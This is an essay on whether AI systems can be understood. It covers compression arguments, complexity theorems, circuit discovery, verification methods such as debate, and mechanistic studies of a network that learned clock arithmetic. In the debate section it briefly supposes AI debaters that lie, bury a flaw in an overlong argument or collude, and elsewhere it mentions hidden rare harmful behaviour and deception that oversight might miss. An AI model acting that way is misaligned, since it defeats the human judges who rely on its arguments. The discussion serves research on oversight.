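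Humphreys' definition sounds like premise 3, but its implications depend heavily on what counts as "relevant". He says this varies with the kind of process, and that one mathematician may need a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to include. Suppose a bank's computer adds up a million payments. If every switching transistor is relevant, the total is essentially opaque to everyone at the bank. If the relevant elements are the list of payments, the carry rule and good evidence that the chip works, an accountant can know all of them. Which elements are relevant depends on what someone wants to find out. An engineer investigating why the chip overheats, for example, needs to know about the transistors.

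Human minds are often opaque to one another in the same sense, as Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) points out, yet people understand their friends well enough to predict their behavior and notice when something is wrong. *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (Alvarado, 2021) argues that some opacity does not come from human limits. Such opacity would be a real problem, but it would not support an argument from bounded human cognition.

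A complete record of the steps can even hide what is relevant. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a mountain of computer tape, and someone would still have to find the turbulence and the temperature in it. In a harder case that Humphreys describes, simulations of many interacting agents sometimes produce large-scale patterns that nobody could have derived without running the simulation. A scientist can name such a pattern and study what disturbs it, but may have no shortcut for predicting it.

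### Understanding as compression

*Understanding as Compression* (Wilkenfeld, 2019) argues that one person understands a thing better than another if she can generate more useful information about it from an accurate and more compact representation. By this measure, the carry rule is worth more than a list of sums. Wilkenfeld describes a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire proof in logic to save time in an exam. If the student had forgotten one step, even a trivial one, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers the plan of the proof and a few general methods, and rebuilds the rest.

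Wilkenfeld measures compactness by minimum description length, which is the length of a general rule plus the length of the extra information needed to recover the data. For a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1, the rule takes one sentence, with nothing to add. For a million random digits, no rule shortens the description. Most data lie in between, and a rule elaborate enough to fit every irregularity is long and tends to predict new cases badly. A complete table of the adder's outputs would take about 2 × 10⁴⁰ bits, while the carry rule fits in a short paragraph.

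Wilkenfeld concludes that what a person has in mind when she understands something complicated must be simpler than the thing itself, because it has to fit in a human mind. People who understand heat know how large numbers of molecules behave together without tracking each one, and can work out more detail if they need it. If he is right, the limited capacity in premise 1 explains why understanding takes this form, but is not enough to show that understanding is impossible. One would also have to show that the system has no compact description that serves the purpose.

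Compression alone is not enough for understanding, though. Zip software can shrink a file of network weights, but that does not help anyone understand the network. The online essay *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes* proposes that understanding also requires local decodability, meaning that one can answer a question about part of the system by consulting a small part of the compressed version. An ordinary zip file is not locally decodable, because answering such a question requires unpacking far more of the file. But local decodability is not sufficient either. If the software compressed the weights in small blocks, a researcher could look up a single weight without unpacking the rest, but she would learn only its value, not how the network works.

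A reader's reply to the essay comes closer, with the example of a block of four weights: 0.587785, −0.809017, 0.809017 and 0.587785. Zip might halve the space they take up. Someone who recognises them as a rotation by 54 degrees (the reply mistakenly says 36) can store them in far less space and also knows what they do. She can work out where any point will end up, and that 20 such rotations in a row will bring it back to where it started. Another commenter suspected that most of zip's saving comes from the wasteful format in which computers store such numbers, which has nothing to do with what a network has learned. Unzipping the file only returns the same weights, whereas an explanation lets a person answer some questions about them.

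### What a summary leaves out

Any compact description leaves something out, and that may be the part that matters. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, recalls two stories about maps. In a tale by Jorge Luis Borges, an empire's cartographers draw a map as large as the empire, and later generations find it useless. The other, possibly a legend, is about Alfred Korzybski, who coined the saying that the map is not the territory. Soldiers under his command in the First World War supposedly died because their map did not show a machine gun. Similarly, a summary of an AI system can match the system almost perfectly and still leave out a rare harmful behaviour.

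Whether this objection succeeds depends on the question. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts what a chatbot will do in all but one in a million typical conversations, and someone wants to know how often the chatbot gives bad medical advice. If the explanation implies a rate of 2%, the true rate is between 1.9999% and 2.0001%, since one in a million is 0.0001%. This is an average-case question, so a small omission changes the answer only slightly.

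Now suppose somebody asks whether there is any conversation in which the chatbot would help build a weapon. The explanation may imply that there is none, but a single exception would make that false, and an explanation that is right on average can miss many exceptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define an explanation's faithfulness only relative to some distribution of inputs. An attacker looking for exceptions will move outside that distribution, where even the average-case answers may be wrong.

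Suppose a saboteur adds gates to the 64-bit adder so that it gives a wrong answer whenever the first number is one particular string of bits. "It adds" is still true of all but one in 2⁶⁴ input pairs, or about one in 18 billion billion. Testing a billion random sums a second would take almost 600 years, on average, to reveal a failure. In the 1990s, the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered a similar but accidental fault in Intel's Pentium processor. It got certain divisions wrong because a table on the chip lacked five entries. Intel estimated that a random division had one chance in nine billion of going wrong.

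An engineer with a diagram of the sabotaged adder could find the fault without testing any sums, because she would see gates that play no part in carrying and ask what they are for. A summary can leave out details and still be reliable. The carry rule omits voltages, timing and the layout of the wires, but it still gives the right sum for every input. The engineer has reason to think that nothing the rule omits can change the answer in a working chip, since she checked the eight cases for one column and saw that the columns repeat. The objection succeeds when a question covers every possible input and the only support for the summary is that it has matched the system on typical ones.

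People are often in that position with neural networks. One weight can serve many behaviours, both rare and common, so a rare behaviour may have no separate part for an engineer to notice.

### One property or the whole

Someone who wants to know only one thing about a system can often ignore most of its details, because a simple fact about the process makes them irrelevant. To tell whether the adder's result will be even, she needs only the last bit of each number and can ignore the other 126 bits. Someone watching a fast shuffle will probably lose track of the ace of spades but still know that the deck has four aces, because shuffling moves cards without adding or removing any.

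Without a fact like that, even a yes-or-no question can take as much work as the whole computation. For example, the sum of two 64-bit numbers sometimes needs a 65th bit. One can check whether it will by starting at the leftmost column. If both bits are 1, the sum needs the extra bit, and if both are 0, it does not. If they differ, the answer depends on whether a carry arrives from the right, so one has to check the next column. With random numbers this takes about two columns on average, and more than ten in only about one case in a thousand. But if the bits differ in each of the first 63 columns, one has to look at all 64, which is as much work as computing the full sum.

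Questions about AI systems vary in the same way. Checking whether a lender's network receives the applicant's age only requires reading its list of inputs. Checking whether it treats older applicants worse is harder, because it could infer age from the length of a credit history. Ruling out deception is harder still, because deception could draw on anything the system has learned about people, language and planning, so researchers can't tell from the question which part of the network to inspect.

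### Cheng's argument from expert systems

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues by contradiction that the best abilities of large language models (LLMs) cannot be fully explained. Cheng first assumes that an LLM can be fully explained, and takes this to mean that some set of human-readable rules completely describes its behaviour on all inputs. Such a set would be equivalent to an expert system, a type of program popular in the 1980s that engineers built by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. But expert systems are strictly weaker than LLMs, so the rules cannot cover everything the model does, which contradicts the assumption. Cheng concludes that the valuable abilities are precisely the ones that readable rules cannot capture.

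The evidence that expert systems are weaker comes from forty years of systems people actually built, but Cheng needs the claim to hold for every readable set of rules that anyone could write. If somebody found readable rules that matched a language model on all inputs, those rules would be an expert system as strong as a language model. This would refute the generalisation about expert systems without creating a contradiction. To rule it out in advance, Cheng would have to show that no readable rules can match a language model, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

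The way engineers built expert systems is also a reason not to generalise from them. These systems depended on what specialists could put into words, and Cheng quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we know more than we can tell". Researchers who study a network don't depend on verbal explanations, because they can read every weight and change any of them to see what happens. They have already recovered a readable method from a small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) from examples.

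Cheng also argues that the obstacle is structure rather than quantity. The *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese classic, describes a butcher named Cook Ding whose skill no manual could convey. In Cheng's analysis, Ding's best cut at each moment depends on the angle of his wrist, the wear on the blade, the gap between the bones and much else, and the best value of each depends on all the others. These quantities are continuous and interdependent, whereas rules are discrete. Cheng thinks the quantities in a language model are continuous and interdependent too.

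People often describe continuous, interdependent quantities in finite strings of symbols. Every planet pulls on every other, and Newton's law of gravitation gives the strength of each pull in one line. Predicting where the planets will be in ten million years is much harder, but that is because it takes so much calculation and precision. A language model is in any case discrete, because it runs on digital hardware with finite precision. Its program and weights amount to a finite list of simple arithmetic instructions, carried out layer after layer in a fixed order. If that list counts as a set of human-readable rules, then rules that match the model already exist and Cheng's argument fails. If it doesn't count because nobody could get through billions of instructions, the obstacle is the number of instructions.

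Even if readable rules couldn't cover everything a network does, the part they missed might not be the valuable part. Recognising cars in ordinary photographs is a valuable ability that hand-written rules never provided reliably. Researchers have nonetheless explained part of how a network does it, which involves detecting wheels. Demichelis makes a claim similar to Cheng's, that freezing rigid rules into a network to make it explainable would remove its adaptability, so old-fashioned AI could do just as well. This is a good argument against replacing a network with rules, but explaining a network doesn't change it, just as writing down the carry rule doesn't make the adder work any worse.

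Cheng's argument about approximation is stronger. Cheng compares describing a continuous process in discrete terms to copying an oil painting in mosaic tiles. Smaller tiles bring the copy closer, but nobody can be certain that it hasn't lost something essential. This is a fair objection to anyone who claims that a good approximation has ruled out every rare failure. Cheng still sees some value in interpretability, since partial explanations can narrow the most dangerous blind spots, and recommends limiting what AI systems have permission to do, so that safety does not depend on seeing inside them. For example, a program with no access to a bank account cannot empty it, whatever its weights compute. Checking that the access controls hold still means accounting for every possible input, but to a much smaller system, which people designed.

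## What theorems say about explaining and checking

Unlike Cheng's generalisation about expert systems, which a better set of rules could refute, a theorem cannot be refuted, although real systems may not satisfy its assumptions. The theorems that people cite to argue that we can't understand AI mostly concern compression and rely on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string.

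The string 010101…, with "01" repeated a million times, has two million characters, but the 19-character Python program `print("01"*1000000)` prints it. Switching programming languages changes the length of the shortest such program by at most a fixed amount, whatever the string, because one can always add a translator from one language to the other.

Some strings have no shorter program that prints them. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 programs with fewer than *n* bits, and each program prints at most one string, so at least one string of every length is incompressible. Most strings can be compressed only slightly, if at all, and fewer than one in 500,000 has a program 20 or more bits shorter than itself.

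It is hard to tell which strings have no short description. The digits of pi look random and pass the usual statistical tests, yet a short program prints a million of them. No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, so failing to find a short description usually does not prove that there is none.

### Two arguments from counting

Yampolskiy applies this to AI by encoding a model, together with the data behind a decision, as one very large whole number. A useful explanation has to be simpler than the model, so he treats explaining as lossless compression, which shrinks a file so that the original can be recovered exactly. Since no method can shrink every file, he concludes that some decisions have no explanation. He considers limiting a system to decisions it can explain, but objects that these would not always be the best ones.

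The counting argument proves that incompressible numbers exist, but it doesn't prove that any trained network is one of them. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained in 2017 without any human games, is almost certainly compressible. Its weights follow from the rules of Go, the training program and random numbers that a computer can generate from a short seed. Repeating the same operations in the same order would produce the same network, so its Kolmogorov complexity is no more than the length of the program and the seed, which is far less than the length of its tens of millions of weights. This reasoning doesn't apply to language models, because the description would have to include the training text, which usually takes up more space than the weights.

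The short description of AlphaGo Zero would not explain any of its moves, and neither would a zipped file of its weights. Conversely, a century of lottery results is probably incompressible, but people understand where the numbers came from.

Yampolskiy's definition of explanation is also less strict than lossless compression, which retains everything. He says an explanation should be simpler than the model "while retaining all relevant, to the decision, information". Suppose a lender's network refuses every applicant who has no income, whatever the other 99 facts are. Then "no income" retains everything relevant to such a refusal and almost nothing about the network.

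His claim about minds with more states than a human mind rests on the same kind of counting. By the pigeonhole principle, if a machine has more states than a person, at least two of its states must correspond to the same state of the person, who cannot tell them apart. The person therefore cannot carry a complete copy of the machine in their head, but whether the argument rules out anything else depends on which states the person confuses.

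A person who can distinguish only nine states could still check an adding machine with billions of states by tracking the remainder when the running total is divided by nine. She would confuse 5 with 14 and with 50,000, but she would always know the correct remainder and would catch most of the machine's mistakes. Although she has fewer states than the machine, she can use a rule that holds for every total it could reach.

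Yampolskiy also appeals to Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He maps decisions to mathematical conjectures and explanations to proofs, and infers that some decisions have no explanation. But Gödel's examples are claims about infinitely many numbers. If a certain network refuses a certain applicant, that fact can always be proved by writing out the network's calculation, which is finite.

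Yampolskiy has in mind a proof that the decision was correct, as when a chess program justifies giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. Some such claims about an unlimited future may be unprovable. If so, the machine could not prove them from the same axioms either, so the limits of the human mind would not be the obstacle.

### Four conditions that cannot all hold

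Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a more precise result, which they call a quadrilemma. They show that four conditions cannot all hold at once:

1. The system operates in a complex environment.
2. It performs well there.
3. Its explanation is interpretable to humans.
4. The explanation is completely faithful.

A completely faithful explanation, as the term is used here, lets someone who follows fixed rules calculate the probability of every possible output to any precision. A system performs well if it gives the right outputs high probability. The environment is complex if, for a typical input *x*, the shortest program that produces the right output *y* when given *x* is long. The length of that program is written C(*y*|*x*).

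Interpretability is the hardest of the four to define, but Suzuki and Wang don't need a definition. They assume that people can understand an explanation only if it is reasonably short. A short explanation can still be baffling, but if the assumption holds, proving that no short explanation exists also proves that no interpretable one does.

Their inequality for a single input and output is:

−log Q(*y*|*x*) + L|*e*| + 2 log(L|*e*| + 1) ≥ C(*y*|*x*) + c

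Q(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the system assigns to *y*, so the first term penalizes bad predictions and is zero if the system is certain of the right output. |*e*| is the number of characters in the explanation, and L is the maximum number of bits per character, which is 7 for plain English text. The third term is small, about 40 bits for an explanation of a million bits, and c is a constant that does not depend on the system, the input or the output. Roughly, the length of the explanation plus the penalty for bad predictions must be at least the complexity of the right output.

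The proof uses the explanation to compress the output. A completely faithful explanation supplies the probability of each output, so it can be used to build a code that gives likely outputs short codewords, much as Morse code gives the letter E a single dot. An output with probability 1/1024 needs about 10 bits. Anyone with the input, the explanation and the codeword can recover the output, so the explanation and codeword together form a program that produces *y* from *x*. By definition, no such program can be shorter than C(*y*|*x*).

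To show why length matters, Suzuki and Wang consider the file of weights and source code for a publicly downloadable model. The file is a completely faithful explanation of the model, but its 7 billion weights, at 8 bits each, come to 56 billion bits. At about 238 English words a minute and 4.6 characters a word, a person reading day and night would get through roughly 4 billion bits a year and need about 14 years to finish. No one could memorise the file, since the record for memorising digits of pi is 70,000, or about 233,000 bits. A thousand readers could split the file and finish in five days, but they would still not understand the model.

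### How much the inequality demands

This arithmetic shows only that one particular explanation is too long. To show that every completely faithful explanation is too long, one would need to know how large the bound is for a real system. Suzuki and Wang give no figure and say there is little hope of computing the complexity of a realistic environment. They hypothesize that language is complex in the relevant sense, since programs generated text poorly until very large models arrived.

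However, a program can always contain the output and print it, so C(*y*|*x*) cannot exceed the length of *y* by more than a constant. If a chatbot's answer is 500 words long, the lower bound on the length of an explanation of its behaviour on that input is never much more than 500 words. A single explanation for all inputs has to satisfy the bound for the most demanding one. If the longest answer the system can give is 70,000 words, that bound is at most about five hours of reading. Reading the weights would take 14 years, and the theorem does not determine how long the shortest completely faithful explanation is.

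Suzuki and Wang note that the inequality also applies to a network's internal workings if one counts its internal numbers as part of its output. That raises the upper bound, potentially to the length of the weights file, but again leaves the actual value unknown.

Combining many questions into one gives a larger bound. Suppose an assistant can recite the phone numbers of a million people, each a random string of seven digits. Each number contains about 23 bits of information, so the correct answer to a request for all of them has a complexity of about 23 million bits. The assistant predicts every number with certainty and incurs no penalty for bad predictions. Any completely faithful explanation has to include all the numbers, so it must contain about 23 million bits.

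The inequality matters in cases like this, where a system has stored information that nobody could work out. If the outputs were complex only because they were random, like coin tosses, even a perfect predictor would incur the full penalty, and the inequality would imply nothing about the explanation. Suzuki and Wang make this point, and their example of the opposite case is an environment where the right output is always the same long, incompressible string. A language model that has memorised a vast number of unrelated facts is partly like the phone assistant, in that no short explanation of it can be completely faithful.

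But the phone assistant is easy to understand, because it looks up a name in a table and reads out the number. Suzuki and Wang maintain that an excessively long explanation is not interpretable, whatever it contains. They consider the objection that a long explanation might be easy to read if it were regular, such as 01 written a million times, and reply that a much shorter explanation would then exist. This answers the objection for repetitive explanations, but the phone numbers have no regularity, and people can still use the directory because they need only one entry at a time.

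Suzuki and Wang's theorem covers only completely faithful explanations, so an explanation that is right 99% of the time could be short without violating it. They leave partial faithfulness to future work and do not conclude that understanding AI is hopeless. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for the application, and they want regulators to assume that every explanation will leave something out. Where some loss of performance is acceptable, they suggest using a simpler substitute model that people can explain completely.

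The quadrilemma is thus a reason to reject premise 3, the demand for every step, rather than a reason to stop trying to understand AI. But it does not help decide which parts are safe to leave out.

### The cost of finding a circuit

Even if a good explanation exists, finding it may take too long. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, study this problem for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's units and the connections between them. A circuit is sufficient for an input if it still gives the same output as the whole network after everything else is removed. Researchers look for small sufficient circuits because they hope a few units will be easier to understand than millions.

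Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient circuit is NP-hard, whether the circuit has to match the network on one input or on every possible input. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Almost all experts believe, though nobody has proved, that any algorithm that solves every case of such a problem would need more steps on some large cases than a computer could carry out.

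The proof translates a known hard problem into a question about a neural network. The problem is to decide, given a list of party guests and who knows whom, whether there is a group of *k* guests who all know each other. With 1,000 guests, there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ possible groups of 20. Adolfi and colleagues build a network with one unit for each guest, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. They set the weights so that a sufficient circuit of a certain size exists exactly when the group does. For a group of three, the circuit has eight units: three for the guests, three for the pairs and the two extra units. A fast way to find the smallest circuits would therefore also solve the party problem quickly, along with thousands of other problems.

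*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows that many versions of the problem stay hard even when the network's depth is limited. Many also stay hard when one accepts a circuit that is only close to the smallest, or an algorithm that sometimes fails.

These results all concern the worst case: they rule out a method that is fast on every network, including networks designed to encode a puzzle about party guests. They do not show that the networks people train are that difficult. Constructing a school timetable is also NP-hard in general, yet schools do it every year. Adolfi and colleagues reply that too little is known about trained networks to assume they are easier than the worst case. They add that existing methods often disagree with one another or find circuits that don't reproduce the network's behaviour. This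 may be because real cases are hard, or because the methods are new.

Some questions about circuits are easy to answer. One can find out which units respond more strongly to the cars in a collection of pictures than to everything else by running the network on each picture and comparing the responses. Adolfi and colleagues also identify a kind of circuit that meets a weaker standard and that a computer can find quickly, called a quasi-minimal circuit. It is sufficient and contains at least one unit whose removal would make it insufficient, but it may also contain units that do nothing useful.

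Such a circuit is easy to find. If we remove a network's million units one at a time, some single removal must break the output, because the whole network gives the right output and the empty one does not. We can find such a point by removing half the units, testing the network, and then removing more units or restoring some, depending on the result. Each test halves the range left to search, so twenty tests are enough, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The circuit just before the break is quasi-minimal. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

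The hardness results apply to any method, even one run by a machine far more intelligent than any human, so they are no evidence that human minds in particular are too limited. They do give premise 4 some support, because they imply that even the best AI assistant could not find the smallest circuit in every network. But the smallest circuit is only one kind of explanation, and a researcher may learn enough from a larger circuit.

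### Undecidable questions and missing shortcuts

Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, implies that no algorithm can determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) applies the theorem to neuroscience and shows that, under certain assumptions, reverse engineering a neural circuit is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it in every case. The paper also describes some standard computational systems that can be reverse engineered.

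Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it does not prevent us from understanding a particular program, and programmers regularly prove things about the software they write. The theorem also depends on programs that may run forever. A neural network that reads a limited amount of text and computes with finite precision always finishes, and it has finitely many possible inputs, so one could in principle test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word-pieces, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs of length 1,000, so exhaustive testing is hopeless because of the number of cases rather than undecidability. Rice's theorem applies more directly to an AI agent with unlimited time and memory, as it does to any other software of that kind.

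Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its outcome faster than by going through all the steps. His best-known candidate is Rule 30, which builds a pattern of black and white cells row by row. Each cell's colour depends only on the three nearest cells in the row above, and a person can learn the rule in a minute. Nobody has found a shortcut for predicting the middle cell of a distant row, or proved that none exists.

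If a network's computation is irreducible, people may have to run the network to find out what it will do. They could still understand the rule it follows, and some facts about its behaviour might remain easy to predict. For example, when the cellular automaton Rule 30 starts from a single black cell, its pattern widens by one cell on each side at every step, so after 1,000 steps it is 2,001 cells wide.

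### Checking a result without repeating the work

Finding the smallest circuit may be hard, but one can check whether a proposed circuit is sufficient for a given input by running it once and comparing its output with the network's. Many other problems have solutions that are much easier to check than to find. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found an example in matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in neural networks.

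A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices by the ordinary method takes *n*³ multiplications, or a billion when *n* is 1,000. Suppose a machine outputs C as the product of two such matrices, A and B. Freivalds' test picks a random list *r* of *n* zeros and ones, multiplies B by *r*, multiplies A by the result, and compares the final list with C times *r*. Each of these three matrix-by-list products takes only *n*² multiplications, so the test takes about 3 million when *n* is 1,000. The two lists always match if C is correct, and they differ at least half the time if any entry of C is wrong.

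For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the machine's answer, C, has 51 instead of 50. If *r* is (1, 1), then B times *r* is (11, 15) and A times that is (41, 93), but C times *r* is (41, 94), so the test catches the error. It also catches the error if *r* is (0, 1). If *r* is (1, 0) or (0, 0), the test misses the error because the wrong entry is multiplied by zero.

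The same reasoning works for any size. If an entry in C is wrong, changing the number in *r* that multiplies it from 0 to 1, while keeping the rest of *r* fixed, changes the difference between the two results by the size of the error. The difference cannot be zero both times, so at least one of the two choices reveals the mistake. With 20 independent tests, an incorrect C passes all of them with a probability of at most 1 in 2²⁰, which is less than one in a million. The 20 tests take 60 million multiplications, about 6% of the number needed to recompute the product.

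Recalculating 20 random entries of C would be a far worse test. If only one of the million entries were wrong, this would find it about once in 50,000 attempts. Freivalds' test does better because it combines all the entries so that a single error shows up half the time. Such methods depend on the mathematical structure of the problem, and we have no similar test for a vague claim such as "this chatbot is honest".

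The test also doesn't show what the matrices mean. Someone could use it to become almost certain that a company had multiplied a network's matrices correctly and still have no idea why the network refused a loan.

### Weak judges and strong provers

In the 1980s computer scientists generalised this idea to interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover she does not trust. For example, suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend claims they are different colours. She shows him one in each hand, puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks whether she did. If the balls look the same to him too, he has to guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

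She can therefore confirm a difference she cannot see, which is relevant to the worry that machines might use distinctions people lack. But she still doesn't know what the colours look like, or even that the difference is one of colour, since her friend might be going by a scratch. The test also fails if he can see the coin.

A more elaborate interactive proof can check claims about sums that are too long for anyone to add up. Let *f* be a polynomial in 100 variables. There are about 10³⁰ ways to set each variable to 0 or 1, and the prover claims to know the total of *f* over all of them. The verifier can calculate *f* for any one choice but cannot add up 10³⁰ results. With all arithmetic done modulo a large prime, the protocol goes as follows.

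1. The prover sends a short polynomial *g* that is supposed to give the total for any value of the first variable, summed over the others.
2. The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) equals the claimed total.
3. She picks a random number *r*, gives the first variable that value, and asks the prover to justify *g*(*r*) in the same way, using the second variable.
4. After 100 rounds every variable has a value, and she calculates *f* herself to check the last claim.

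If the original total is false, the prover must send a false *g* to pass step 2. Two different polynomials of degree 3 can agree at no more than three points, so if the verifier chooses *r* from a billion numbers, the prover almost certainly has to defend another falsehood in the next round. Over 100 rounds, the chance that the verifier accepts a false total is at most 300 in a billion. In 1990 Adi Shamir built on this method to prove that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

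These proofs need a question that can be stated in exact mathematical form, and most questions about the world can't be. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Amodei proposed an alternative that uses a human judge. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, each trying to win, and a person decides which argued better. The researchers hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

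Suppose one debater overstates the total of a million invoices. The other disagrees, and the judge asks the first for the subtotal of each half. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong, and the opponent points to it. They keep splitting the disputed part in half, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single invoice, which the judge can read. Irving and colleagues prove that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing power can settle the same large class of problems as in Shamir's theorem. In a first experiment, their judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose the pixels.

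The invoice debate works because the honest debater knows which half is wrong. Beth Barnes and Christiano pointed out in 2020 that a dishonest debater could present an argument with so many steps that neither side can find the flaw. The opponent may be sure the conclusion is false but unable to point to the faulty step.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras try to solve this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then challenges one of these estimates, and the debate moves on to that smaller claim. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover cannot show to be wrong, so it does not need to locate the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win under these rules with about as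 much computing power as its opponent.

The proof assumes that the argument is stable, which roughly means that small changes in the probabilities of its parts change the probability of the conclusion only slightly. An argument with a million steps, all of which must hold, is not stable. If each step is 99.9999% likely and the steps are independent, the conclusion is only 37% likely. Mathematicians write very long chains of reasoning, but a proof assistant can check each step mechanically, which is not possible for an argument about medicine or politics.

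Debate also requires that the judge answer the final small question correctly and that the debaters not collude. If the last step depends on a concept the judge cannot form, breaking the argument into smaller pieces won't help. Only experiments can show how well real people judge such debates.

Even a perfect debate about one answer shows only that this answer is right, and the system might be wrong or dishonest the next time. To rule that out, the debaters would have to argue about the system's behavior on every possible input, and the opponent of a false claim might never find the input that refutes it. If two debaters without a circuit diagram argued about whether the sabotaged adder ever fails, the judge would probably decide that it never does.

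## What studies of the insides of networks have found

An engineer with a circuit diagram can find the fault in the sabotaged adder. Nobody has such a diagram for a trained network, so interpretability researchers have to work one out from its weights. They have come closest to doing this with a small network that learned to add.

### A network that learned clock arithmetic

On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 is 1, because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to do such sums on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, where 100 + 20 is 7. The network was a small transformer, the design that language models use, with a little over 200,000 weights. Its training data contained the answers to 30% of the 12,769 possible sums.

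A network trained on a set of sums at first memorised their answers and got most other sums wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. The network had evidently found a general method, and Neel Nanda worked out from the weights what it was.

The method places the numbers around a circle. Let *w* = 2π*k*/113, where *k* is a whole number called the frequency. To add *a* and *b*, the network does the following.

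1. It turns *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), the coordinates of a point at angle *wa* on the circle, and does the same for *b*.
2. It adds the two angles, using the school identities cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. It gives every possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others.
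4. It does this for several frequencies at once, adds up the scores, and outputs the answer with the highest total.

The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, each number is 14/113 of a turn further round than the one before. Ignoring whole turns, 100 is at 44/113 of a turn and 20 is at 54/113. These add up to 98/113, which is the position of 7. Because 113 steps always make a whole number of turns, the network never has to subtract 113.

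On a single circle, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 15 is next to the right answer, 7, and scores 0.998. But at frequency 35, 15 is almost opposite 7 and scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer totals 5 and no wrong answer totals more than about 2.6.

Nobody chose this method, and hardly anyone would think of using trigonometry to add whole numbers. But a person who remembers the trigonometric identities can follow it in a few minutes, so training can evidently produce a procedure that seems strange to people but that they can still understand.

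### How Nanda and colleagues tested it

An explanation can fit a network's behaviour and still be wrong, so Nanda and colleagues looked for several kinds of evidence. Of the 56 frequencies the network could have used, only six had noticeable strength in its first layer, including the five above. A formula with five cosine terms accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million output scores.

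They also deleted parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies sharply raised the loss (the measure of error that training reduces). When they deleted everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful. In another test, they replaced 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple trigonometric formulas, which raised the loss by 3% and did not affect accuracy.

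The explanation also accounted for the delayed jump. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did at different points in training, both with only the five frequencies and without them. The circular method began to form after about 1,400 passes and was in place by about 9,400. Performance on new sums stayed poor throughout that time and improved only when training removed the memorised answers. Someone who knew what to measure inside the network could therefore have watched the ability develop before it showed in tests from outside.

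### What later work corrected

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to do addition on a 59-hour clock and concluded that the earlier account did not fit all of them, because some used a different method. They called the original method the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

A Pizza network finds the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the pairs 1 and 5, 2 and 4, and 7 and 11 all add up to 6 (18 is equivalent to 6), and their midpoints all lie on the line through 3, the centre and 9, so the line identifies the total. The method fails for numbers opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their midpoint is the centre whatever the total. Networks solve this problem by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When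 Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% when it used three.

Both accounts described what went into the hidden units and what came out, but not how the units turned one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues explained this step for Pizza networks in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024). Each hidden unit in effect calculates the area of a thin rectangle under a curve. Together, the rectangles approximate the whole area under the curve, and that area is proportional to the cosine the network needs.

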